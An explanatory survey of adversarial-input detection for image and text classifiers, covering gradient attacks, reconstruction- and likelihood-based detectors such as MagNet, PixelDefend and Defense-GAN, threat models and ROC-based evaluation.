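# Detecting adversarial inputs with reconstruction and likelihood scores: combination with classifiers and evaluation

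## Adversarial inputs, detectors and what an attacker may know

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually it is a photograph with changes too small to matter to a person, and an image classifier that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. One defence is to train classifiers that resist such changes. Another is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector. The detectors discussed here use a model of natural inputs, meaning inputs that nobody has tampered with. They score each input by how badly the model reconstructs it or by how low a probability the model assigns to it, and the system refuses to label any input whose score exceeds a threshold.

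### Classifiers, budgets and one small picture

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns a label. For each possible class the network computes one real number, the logit of that class, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the list of logits as $Z(x)$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one,

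$$F(x)_i = \frac{\exp(Z(x)_i)}{\sum_j \exp(Z(x)_j)},$$

and the label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest of these. People often read that largest value as the classifier's confidence. It is a poor alarm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made a network mislabel 89.4% of a set of altered handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%.

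Those digits came from MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the evidence on detectors comes from these sets, and recent work still uses them. For example, *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) tests adversarial detection on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. MNIST is the least reliable guide of the three. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors. Some detectors forced them to make slightly larger changes to MNIST images, but the altered CIFAR-10 images still looked the same as the originals.

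*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an adversarial input. Given a classifier $C$, a natural input $x$ with true label $y$, a distance $D$ and a small number $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget, an altered input $x'$ is adversarial if $D(x,x') \le \epsilon$ and $C(x') \ne y$. Ideally, the definition would require the alteration to leave the content of the picture unchanged, but nobody has a formula for that, so researchers use a distance instead. The common ones are $L_0$, the number of pixels that differ; $L_2$, the Euclidean distance; and $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single value. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

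The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in $L_\infty$. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attack may change each of the picture's 3,072 values by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere between 112 and 128. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) shows one CIFAR-10 test image beside copies that several attacks altered within this budget. The change is about 3% of the range, and a viewer can barely see it. A budget should be stated with its distance measure, because changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an $L_2$ distance of about 1.74 when values run from 0 to 1. Even smaller changes can be enough on ImageNet, where Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attack made the Inception v3 network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

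Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which scores an input as $w^\top x$, to explain how a small perturbation can have a large effect. Changing every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the increase is about $96m$. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its changes mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same method to work on them.

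### Gradient attacks

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss $L$, which measures how wrong its output is. A gradient attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input's pixels to raise the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same 2014 paper, does this in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that hurts:

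$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x,y)).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each step it projects the result back into the set of inputs that the budget allows, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started projected gradient descent (PGD) from random points within the perturbation budget and made it the standard test. The basic iterative method (BIM), which appears in many detector papers, is nearly the same attack without the random start.

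The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\big(\max_{i\ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\big),$$

where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The second term falls as the logit of $t$ overtakes all the others, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$. A large $\kappa$ therefore gives inputs that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, at the price of a larger change. A binary search picks the constant $c$.

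The choice of attack can change a result substantially. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on its own adversarial inputs, at a budget of 8/255. It correctly labelled 87.3% of natural test images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten points. On MNIST the usual $L_\infty$ budget is much larger, 0.3 of the pixel range, because the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay legible. At that budget, FGSM reduced an ordinarily trained network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

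### The off-manifold hypothesis

Almost all possible combinations of an image's 3,072 colour values look like static. Photographs of trucks and airplanes occupy a tiny part of that space, which researchers picture as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) describes the hope behind model-based detection, which is that natural inputs lie on the manifold and adversarial inputs very probably lie off it. If this holds, a model fitted only to natural data can measure how far an input is from the manifold, and the defender needs no examples of attacks.

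A detector trained on examples of attacks learns to recognize those particular attacks. Meng describes one that flagged many natural images when trained on slight perturbations, and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones.

The best direct test of the hypothesis is in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018). They built a dataset from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by known amounts, so that they knew the surface exactly. They attacked a classifier with PGD and then searched for the point on the surface nearest to each adversarial image. That point was almost always the original image, which means the attack had moved the image off the surface nearly at a right angle. A rougher version of the experiment on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, gave the same result.

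This helps a detector, but small perturbations may still be hard to detect. If the distance to the surface equals the size of the perturbation, a smaller perturbation gives a weaker signal, and the errors of an imperfect model of natural data can hide that signal.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect such attacks. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) study the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the space containing it. They prove that, in two-layer networks, this gap does not reduce accuracy on natural data but makes the network more vulnerable to changes that move an input off the surface where the data lies. The intuition is that training puts little constraint on the network in directions along which the training examples do not vary.

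Song and colleagues fitted a generative model to unmodified CIFAR-10 images and found that attacks within 8/255 systematically lowered the log-probability the model assigned. Random noise also lowered the log-probability, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. The score therefore reflects departure from natural data rather than classifier error, so a detector that relies on it may reject grainy photographs that the system still needs to label.

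There are two deeper objections. The first is that even a perfect measure of distance to the surface would pass adversarial images that lie on it. Stutz and colleagues also ran attacks that altered the internal code from which a generative model produces an image, and found images on or near the surface that still fooled the classifier. These were considerably harder to find and involved visible changes, such as an 8 without its tail. The second objection is that PGD's objective doesn't reward staying near natural data, so the tendency of ordinary attacks to leave the surface may be a property of the attacks people happened to run rather than of adversarial inputs in general. Carlini and Wagner concluded roughly this from the ten detectors they studied, finding that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial inputs were not.

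In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to models that process images and text together, using the models' internal vectors (embeddings) instead of pixels. They argue that altering an input adversarially moves its embedding farther, on average, from a randomly chosen natural one, and they base a score on that distance.

### Thresholds and error rates

A score $s(x)$ becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold $\tau$. If high scores are suspicious, the detector flags $x$ when $s(x) > \tau$. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of natural inputs it flags, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of adversarial inputs it lets through. Raising $\tau$ lowers the FPR and raises the FNR.

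A defender can measure the FPR with natural images alone. Meng fixes an acceptable rate in advance and sets the threshold on held-out natural data to meet it. Measuring the FNR also requires adversarial images, and the result depends on the attacker. A detector that misses 2% of FGSM images may miss all the images from a different attack, so an FNR reported without its attack is close to meaningless.

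The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off across all thresholds $\tau$ by plotting the share of adversarial inputs caught, $1-\mathrm{FNR}$, against the FPR. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Many detector papers, including the one by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, report AUC as a main result.

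A detector can have a high AUC and still miss every adversarial input at a low FPR. If 5% of natural images are odd enough to score above every adversarial input and the rest score below, the AUC is 0.95, but the detector catches nothing at any threshold that keeps the FPR under 5%. Carlini and colleagues recommend an ROC curve for any defence that rejects inputs, because it shows how the choice of threshold affects the share of natural inputs wrongly rejected.

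### What the attacker knows

A static attack targets only the classifier. An adaptive attack targets the classifier and detector together, usually by adding the detector's score to the quantity the attacker optimises. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested was an MNIST classifier with an extra class for adversarial inputs, trained on examples of attacks. It caught 98.5% of the adversarial inputs from a static Carlini-Wagner attack. When they ran the same attack adaptively, against the retrained network itself, it succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ change it needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

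PixelDefend, the defence that Song and colleagues built on their probability finding, also failed. It moves each input towards higher probability before classifying it, and its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier was 46% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack on the full pipeline that reduced this accuracy to 9%.

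An adaptive attack requires the attacker to know something about the defence. In the usual terminology, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the parameters; a grey-box attacker knows the design but not the parameters; and a black-box attacker knows neither. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a "no-box" attacker, who has no direct access, and notes that white-box has become the most common evaluation setting because it allows the strongest attacks.

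Carlini and colleagues defend that practice with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues see almost no value in tests against an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and they consider passing such a test the bare minimum.

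Papers use terms such as "black-box" differently, which changes what a result means. A review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, uses "black-box" only for an attacker who can observe nothing but the target model's outputs. Meng assumes throughout that the attacker knows the classifier completely, and calls an attack black-box when the attacker does not know the defence's parameters. The black-box tests of MagNet used published attacks run against the classifier without the defence. These are static attacks, which Carlini and Wagner call "zero-knowledge".

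Carlini and Wagner also use the term "black-box", but their attacker knows more, including what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it. The attacker trains a substitute detector, attacks it, and relies on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool another. This is closest to what Meng calls a grey-box attack. A detector reported to "withstand black-box attacks" may therefore have been tested against an attacker who knew its type and training, or against one who did not know it existed.

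## How reconstruction and likelihood scores are computed

The simplest detectors score an input without using the classifier. Besides reconstruction error and probability, some use an estimate of how the probability would change if the input changed slightly.

### Autoencoder error

An autoencoder is a network that learns to copy its input to its output by way of an internal code. An encoder turns the image $x$ into the code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image, $ae(x)$. For MagNet, Meng trains the autoencoder on natural images only, minimising the average distance between each image and its copy:

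$$L(X_{\text{train}}) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \|x - ae(x)\|_2.$$

Common implementations square the distance. After training the weights stay fixed, and the reconstruction score of a new input is

$$E(x) = \|x - ae(x)\|_p.$$

The network learns to copy patterns that are common in natural images, so Meng expects a small reconstruction error on inputs from the same source as the training set and a larger error on anything else.

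The choice of $p$ decides which errors count most. The $L_1$ norm adds up the absolute errors, while the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared errors, so a few large errors weigh more. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels valued from 0 to 1, a copy that is off by 0.01 at every pixel has an $L_1$ error of 7.84 and an $L_2$ error of 0.28. A copy that is perfect except at four pixels, each off by 0.5, has an $L_1$ error of 2 and an $L_2$ error of 1. The faint, widespread error is therefore the more suspicious of the two under $L_1$ but the less suspicious under $L_2$. Attackers can produce either kind of change, so Meng runs one detector with each norm and rejects the input if either flags it.

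The reconstruction error $E(x)$ reveals a perturbation only if the autoencoder fails to copy it, and the training loss does not require this failure. A network that copied every possible input perfectly would have zero loss, but it would also give every adversarial input a score of zero. The limited code is supposed to prevent this, because it should have room only for natural patterns. However, MagNet's autoencoder for CIFAR-10 has just three small convolutional layers and no pooling layer to shrink the image, so its architecture does little to force it to discard detail.

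### Why natural and adversarial errors overlap

A little algebra shows how the score can fail before anyone attacks it. Write the altered input as $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is the perturbation. For a small $\delta$, the autoencoder's output moves by about $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of its derivatives at $x$. The error in the copy is then roughly

$$\big(x - ae(x)\big) + \big(\delta - J\delta\big).$$

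The left-hand bracket is the natural image's reconstruction error. The right-hand bracket is the error that the perturbation adds, which is zero if the autoencoder reproduces the perturbation exactly.

Even if an autoencoder removes the perturbation completely, its reconstruction error may not separate adversarial images from clean ones, because the error varies so much among natural images. Suppose a photograph of a plane against the sky has an $L_2$ error of 2 and a cluttered street scene has an error of 6. Adding a perturbation of $L_2$ size 1 to each, at right angles to the existing error, raises the errors to $\sqrt{4+1} \approx 2.24$ and $\sqrt{36+1} \approx 6.08$. The altered plane image still has a much lower error than the unaltered street scene, so any threshold that flags the first also flags the second.

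Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured this overlap in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Example Detection by Disentangled Representation*. One of their baselines was an autoencoder that scored inputs by pixel error, as MagNet does. On CIFAR-10, against PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 1, its AUC was 0.505. At a threshold that passed 90% of natural images, it flagged 9.9% of adversarial images, about the same rate as the 10% of natural images it flagged. With a larger budget of 0.15 in $L_\infty$, which is about 38/255 and nearly five times the usual budget, the AUC rose only to 0.778.

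The same baseline shows why early results on MNIST looked so good. Its AUC was 0.999 against FGSM with an $L_2$ budget of 10, but 0.655 against PGD with a budget of 2. PGD was the better attack and also made smaller changes, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects, but both suggest that pixel error works when the attacker makes large, crude changes. All of these attacks were static. As a remedy, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues propose feeding the classifier's output into the reconstruction as well.

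### Searching a generator for the closest image

Another way to stop a model from copying perturbations is to restrict what it can output. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator $G$, which turns a short random vector $z$ into an image, and a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real. After training, a defender needs only the generator. If training has gone well, everything $G$ produces looks like natural data.

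Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, use such a generator to reconstruct an input. They search for the vector whose image comes closest to the input,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2,$$

and take the distance that remains, $\|G(z^*) - x\|_2^2$, as the score. The reconstruction can contain a perturbation only if some $z$ produces it. The images that $G$ can produce form a surface with no more dimensions than $z$ has, which makes this a fairly literal version of measuring distance to the manifold.

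The minimisation cannot be solved exactly, so Samangouei and colleagues approximate it by running $L$ steps of gradient descent from each of $R$ random vectors and keeping the best result. They usually use 200 steps and 10 restarts, or 2,000 steps per image in total. Restarts are needed because the distance has many local minima. If the search gets stuck in a bad one, a natural image is left with a large error and the detector wrongly flags it as adversarial.

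The detection tests support this. Samangouei and colleagues altered images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, using FGSM on a substitute network. The ROC curves improved with more steps and restarts, and the number of restarts had a very large effect. However, when the classifier labels the reconstruction instead of the original, its accuracy under attack falls once the number of steps $L$ passes a certain point, because a long search begins to reproduce parts of the perturbation.

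Small perturbations were hard to detect at low false-positive rates, largely because they move an image only a short squared distance. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves an image by up to 70.6, while changing them by 0.1 moves it by up to 7.8. The generator's errors on natural images are the same size in both cases. The favourable results came from perturbations of 0.3, which make Fashion-MNIST pictures hard even for a person to recognise.

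Reconstruction errors on natural images could, in principle, shrink too. Samangouei and colleagues cite a result that the average distance from a natural image to the nearest generated one goes to zero if the GAN has enough capacity and its training converges to the true distribution. They also warn that GANs are difficult to train and that a poorly trained one hurts performance on both natural and adversarial inputs.

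Diffusion models are easier to train and have largely replaced earlier generators. During training, a network learns to predict random noise added to natural images in many small steps. To produce an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. *DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) uses this whole process as $G$ and searches over the starting noise. Five gradient steps from each of five starting points were enough, and one MNIST image took 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.675 seconds for Defense-GAN at its usual setting.

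A search this short does not find the best possible reconstruction. Silva and colleagues observe that natural images reach a smaller error than adversarial ones after the same number of steps, so their score partly reflects how quickly the error falls. They report an AUC between 0.99 and 1 on five attacks, including FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks). For DeepFool and Elastic Net, which try to keep the change to the image small, they plot ROC curves that vary with the number of diffusion steps.

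The same caution applies to these figures as to Defense-GAN's. The experiments used MNIST and KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the same format, and the perturbation budget for FGSM and PGD on MNIST was 0.3. Silva uses "white-box" to mean that the attacker knows the classifier, and none of the attacks described was designed to keep the reconstruction error low. An AUC near 1 on small greyscale characters is also weak evidence that the method would work on photographs.

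### Likelihood from pixel predictions

A likelihood score replaces the distance with a probability. The model behind PixelDefend, the 2017 defence by Song and colleagues, is PixelCNN, which reads an image row by row and predicts each colour value from those before it. For each position it outputs a probability for every one of the 256 possible values. Multiplying the probabilities of the values that actually occur gives the probability of the image:

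$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 factors, and their product is far too small for a computer to store, so implementations add their logarithms to get $\log p(x)$.

Researchers usually report the likelihood in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. If a model gives the three values of a toy image conditional probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the image has probability 1/64, which is 6 bits, or 2 bits per dimension. A model that had learned nothing and gave each possible value probability 1/256 would score 8 bits per dimension. Lower scores mean more probable images, and small differences in score correspond to very large differences in probability. A rise of 0.1 bits per dimension on a CIFAR-10 image adds about 307 bits, which makes the image about $2^{307}$ times less probable.

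An adversarial perturbation raises the score because it makes neighbouring pixels differ in ways that are rare in natural images. Each altered value is harder to predict, and it also makes the values that follow harder to predict by giving them a misleading context.

A raw log-probability has no obvious scale, so Song and colleagues convert it into a p-value by ranking. Let $T$ be the number of training images that the model finds no more probable than the new input, out of $N$ training images in all. Then

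$$p = \frac{T+1}{N+1}.$$

Suppose nine training images have log-probabilities of −80, −84, −87, −90, −92, −95, −99, −104 and −118. A new input scores −110. Only the image at −118 is less probable, so $T = 1$ and $p = 2/10 = 0.2$. If an attacker alters the input and its score drops to −125, then $T = 0$ and $p = 0.1$, the lowest possible value with nine training images. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the lowest possible value is about 0.00002.

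If the input comes from the same distribution as the training images, every rank is equally likely, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs about 5% of the time. This makes p-values easier to interpret than log-probabilities, but it doesn't improve detection, because ranking keeps the inputs in the same order. The method also relies on the model assigning similar likelihoods to new natural images and training images. A model that had memorised its training set would give new natural images low ranks, and the detector would flag too many of them. Song and colleagues checked for this and found that the p-values of natural test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.

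The detection tests used CIFAR-10 images altered by up to 8 levels per colour value. The p-values best separated natural images from those altered by random noise, FGSM and BIM, which make larger changes. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack shifted the p-values less, but still clearly. The attacker knew the classifier's weights but did not account for PixelCNN.

### Perplexity, the same score for text

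Language models predict each token, meaning a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it, so the same product gives the probability of a text. Perplexity is the usual way to report it. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})\Big).$$

Perplexity equals 2 raised to the average number of bits per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

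A four-token sentence might have conditional probabilities of 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/8. Their negative base-2 logarithms are 4, 3, 2 and 3 bits, so the average is 3 bits and the perplexity is 2^3 = 8. If an attacker replaces the last token with one that the model gives a probability of 1/32,768, or 15 bits, the average rises to 6 bits and the perplexity to 64, which a threshold could easily catch.

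A single strange token raises perplexity less in a longer text. If the text has 40 tokens and the other 39 contribute 3 bits each, the average is 3.3 bits and the perplexity is about 9.8. Computing perplexity over short windows avoids this dilution, but a long natural text contains many windows, and any of them may have high perplexity because of a rare name or a typing error. The signal also depends on the attack, since a string of random characters is very improbable, but replacing a word with a common synonym may hardly change the perplexity.

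Reconstruction scores can also be computed for text. Because words are discrete, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues first turn each sentence into an embedding and then measure how badly their network reconstructs it. Against two attacks that substitute synonyms, the AUC was 0.78 and 0.79 on film reviews, and 0.82 and 0.89 on news articles. Their network also takes the classifier's output as input, so these numbers, if anything, overstate how well reconstruction works on its own.

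### When the wrong images are more probable

A generative model can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar kinds of images than to the kind it was trained on, contrary to the assumption behind likelihood scores. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes $\log p(x)$ exactly, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the SVHN images 2.389, where lower values mean higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits in favour of SVHN.

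The whole distribution of house-number scores was higher, so outliers were not responsible. PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder that also estimates likelihood, showed the same pattern, as did other pairs of datasets. For example, a Glow model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave its own test images 2.958 bits per dimension and MNIST digits 1.833. The effect runs in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

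Nalisnick and colleagues looked for the cause inside Glow. The model is an invertible function $f$ that maps an image to a code $z = f(x)$ with a simple known distribution, and its log-probability has two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. The codes of the house numbers were slightly less probable than those of CIFAR-10 images, as they should be, but the stretching term was much higher and outweighed the difference. The stretching term cannot be the whole explanation, because the house numbers still received higher likelihoods from a version of the model trained with the same stretching for every image. The paper's analysis attributes the gap to the means and variances of the two datasets and to the curvature of the model's log-density.

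The role of variance is easier to see with a vector of 3,072 independent values drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The all-zeros vector has the highest density, and its log density is about 0.72 bits per dimension above that of a typical draw. Yet draws almost never fall near it, because almost all of them have a length close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. Similarly, images of house numbers vary less than photographs of animals and vehicles, and their smooth areas are easy to predict from neighbouring pixels, so a model can assign them high density even if they are not typical of its distribution.

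Much of a detector's score therefore depends on low-level detail such as smoothness, so the score is a weak indicator of what the picture shows. PixelDefend's p-value has the same problem because only low ranks count as suspicious. An input that is more probable than every training image gets a p-value of 1. Flagging both ends of the ranking would catch many of the house-number images, but it would also flag some natural pictures with large plain areas.

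Small adversarial perturbations still lower the likelihood of a given image, because they add fine noise that is hard to predict. But the detector does not have the original image for comparison. An altered picture of a plane in an empty sky can have a higher likelihood than an unaltered picture of a frog among leaves, so the scores of clean and adversarial images overlap here too.

One proposed fix is a likelihood ratio, which compares an image's probability under the main model with its probability under a second model, in the hope that the low-level detail cancels. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) tests this idea, again with models trained on CIFAR-10 and with house numbers as the foreign images. One version of the ratio had an AUC of 0.947 at normal brightness. The AUC rose to 0.995 when the images were darkened to a fifth of their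 brightness, and fell to 0.312 at 1.8 times the brightness, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This dependence on brightness shows that the ratio did not cancel the low-level detail. Another version varied less, with an AUC between 0.653 and 0.963 across the same range.

### Gradients of the log-density

A detector can use the gradient of the log-likelihood, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, instead of the likelihood itself. The gradient points towards more probable images, and its length measures how steeply the log-likelihood rises. Confusingly, the literature on diffusion models calls this gradient the "score". A diffusion model estimates it as a by-product of learning to remove noise. An input that has been pushed off the natural data should have a longer gradient, pointing back towards that data.

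Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, found that a single gradient is unreliable. On 200 natural and adversarial ImageNet images, most natural ones had shorter gradients at any given noise level, but the two groups overlapped considerably at every level, and performance depended heavily on which level they chose. They therefore average over many levels. The expected perturbation score is

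$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim U(0,T)}\, \nabla_x \log p_t(x),$$

where $p_t$ is the distribution of natural images after $t$ steps of added noise. To compute it, they add noise to the input at a range of levels, ask a pre-trained diffusion model for the gradient at each level and take the mean. Only light noise is useful. They stop at step 20 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10 and at step 50 on ImageNet.

The Gaussian case shows why this might work. If natural data has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the gradient at $x$ is $-(x-\mu)/\sigma^2$. This gradient averages zero over natural inputs, and a perturbation $\delta$ shifts it by $-\delta/\sigma^2$. Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for the averaged gradient, and also show that the shift shrinks if too much noise is added. They acknowledge that photographs are far from Gaussian, so the case for the method rests on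 its experiments.

$S(x)$ is a vector with as many entries as the image, but a detector needs one number. The full method computes this number by comparing $S(x)$ with the vectors of a set of natural images, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD uses a similarity function, called a kernel, to test whether $S(x)$ is as similar to the natural images' vectors as they are to each other. The length of $S(x)$ could also serve as the score, but it discards the vector's direction.

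Each step improved detection on ImageNet. Against BIM with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255, the length of a single gradient gave an AUC of 0.72, the length of the averaged gradient gave 0.92, and the comparison with natural images gave 1.00. The full method had an AUC of 1.0000 on the six other attacks in the same comparison. Some of those attacks used an $L_2$ budget of 4/255. Taken literally, changing one colour value by four levels would use up that whole budget, so the paper probably uses a rescaled distance.

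Perfect separation at half the usual $L_\infty$ budget is far better than anything achieved with pixel error, and it was achieved on photographs instead of digits. The result is still static, meaning it doesn't cover attacks designed to evade the detector. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe two of their attacks, AutoAttack and the Minimum-Margin Attack, as adaptive, but both target the classifier. In their problem statement, they assume the attacker has the classifier and some natural images, and they don't mention the detector. Each AUC was also computed from 500 natural and 500 adversarial images, too few to measure a false-positive rate much below 1% with any precision.

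More recent work has moved away from scoring pixels one image at a time. GeoDetect (2026) measures distances between embeddings. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test whether a batch of inputs as a whole could have come from natural data. They use the classifier's internal features, so their score no longer depends on the inputs alone. They justify the change partly by noting that a diffusion-based detector had proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

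Their other complaint is that MMD mainly detects a shift in the average and loses power quickly as batches shrink. In their example, an MMD test detected 91% of adversarial batches of 100 images, but only 59% of batches of 20. USAD compares how widely the features spread and how they respond to added noise. It sets its threshold by repeatedly shuffling the batch together with a reference set of natural images, a method similar to PixelDefend's ranking.

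Zhou and colleagues tested USAD on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 8/255 and batches of 10 to 80 images, of which as few as 20% were adversarial. At a budget of 4/255, it detected essentially every batch of ten. They also ran an adaptive attack and report that USAD remained effective, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had reported of their own detector. But USAD flags whole batches, so it does not identify which inputs are adversarial, and a harmless change in the incoming images can also trigger it.

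## Ways to combine a detector with a classifier

A detector only flags inputs, so a working system also needs a rule for assigning labels. Designs differ in how much the detector and the classifier share. Some keep the two separate, some let the detector use the classifier's output, and some train a single model to do both jobs.

### A gate in front of the classifier

The loosest arrangement is a gate, in which the detector scores each input first and the system refuses to label any input whose score is beyond the threshold. The classifier receives all other inputs unchanged and labels them as it would with no defence. Adding a gate to an existing classifier requires no retraining.

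A gate can combine several detectors, usually with an OR rule, which rejects an input if any detector flags it. An adversarial input must then evade every detector, so the combination misses no more adversarial inputs than its best detector does alone. The combination can also raise more false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 1% of natural inputs will together flag 1% if they all flag the same inputs and 3% if no two flag the same input. Another detector is therefore worth adding only if it catches adversarial inputs that the others miss. Two detectors that measure pixel error with different norms may add little to each other, because an attack that keeps the error small everywhere evades both.

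The main weakness of a gate is that it does not protect the classifier from the inputs it lets through. A perturbation too small to stand out from the normal variation in scores reaches an undefended classifier intact, and good attackers look for small perturbations.

### MagNet, a gate with a repair step

Meng designed MagNet to deal with this weakness. MagNet has one or more detectors and rejects the input $x$ if any detector flags it. Otherwise, the reformer, an autoencoder trained on natural images, replaces $x$ with its reconstruction $ae(x)$, and the classifier labels the reconstruction. MagNet reconstructs every accepted input, including natural ones, because it cannot tell which accepted inputs still need repair.

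A good reformer should barely change natural images but move adversarial ones back towards natural data. Random noise can also disrupt a carefully chosen perturbation, but it alters both kinds of image equally. An autoencoder that has learned to copy only natural patterns should mostly remove other patterns. The detectors catch inputs far from natural data, which the reformer is unlikely to repair faithfully, and the reformer handles inputs close to natural data, where detection is hard.

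For CIFAR-10, Meng used a reformer, one detector based on $L_1$ reconstruction error and two detectors that compare the classifier's outputs on $x$ and $ae(x)$. The autoencoder learned to remove slight Gaussian noise from natural images, and no part of the defence trained on adversarial inputs. The tests used ten static attacks and counted an input as handled if MagNet either rejected it or labelled it correctly. Some of the CIFAR-10 results were:

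| Attack | Without defence | With MagNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $L_\infty$ budget 0.025 | 46.0% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, $L_2$ budget 0.25 | 18.4% | 76.3% |
| Iterative, $L_2$ budget 0.50 | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_2$ | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_\infty$ | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $L_0$ | 0.0% | 77.5% |

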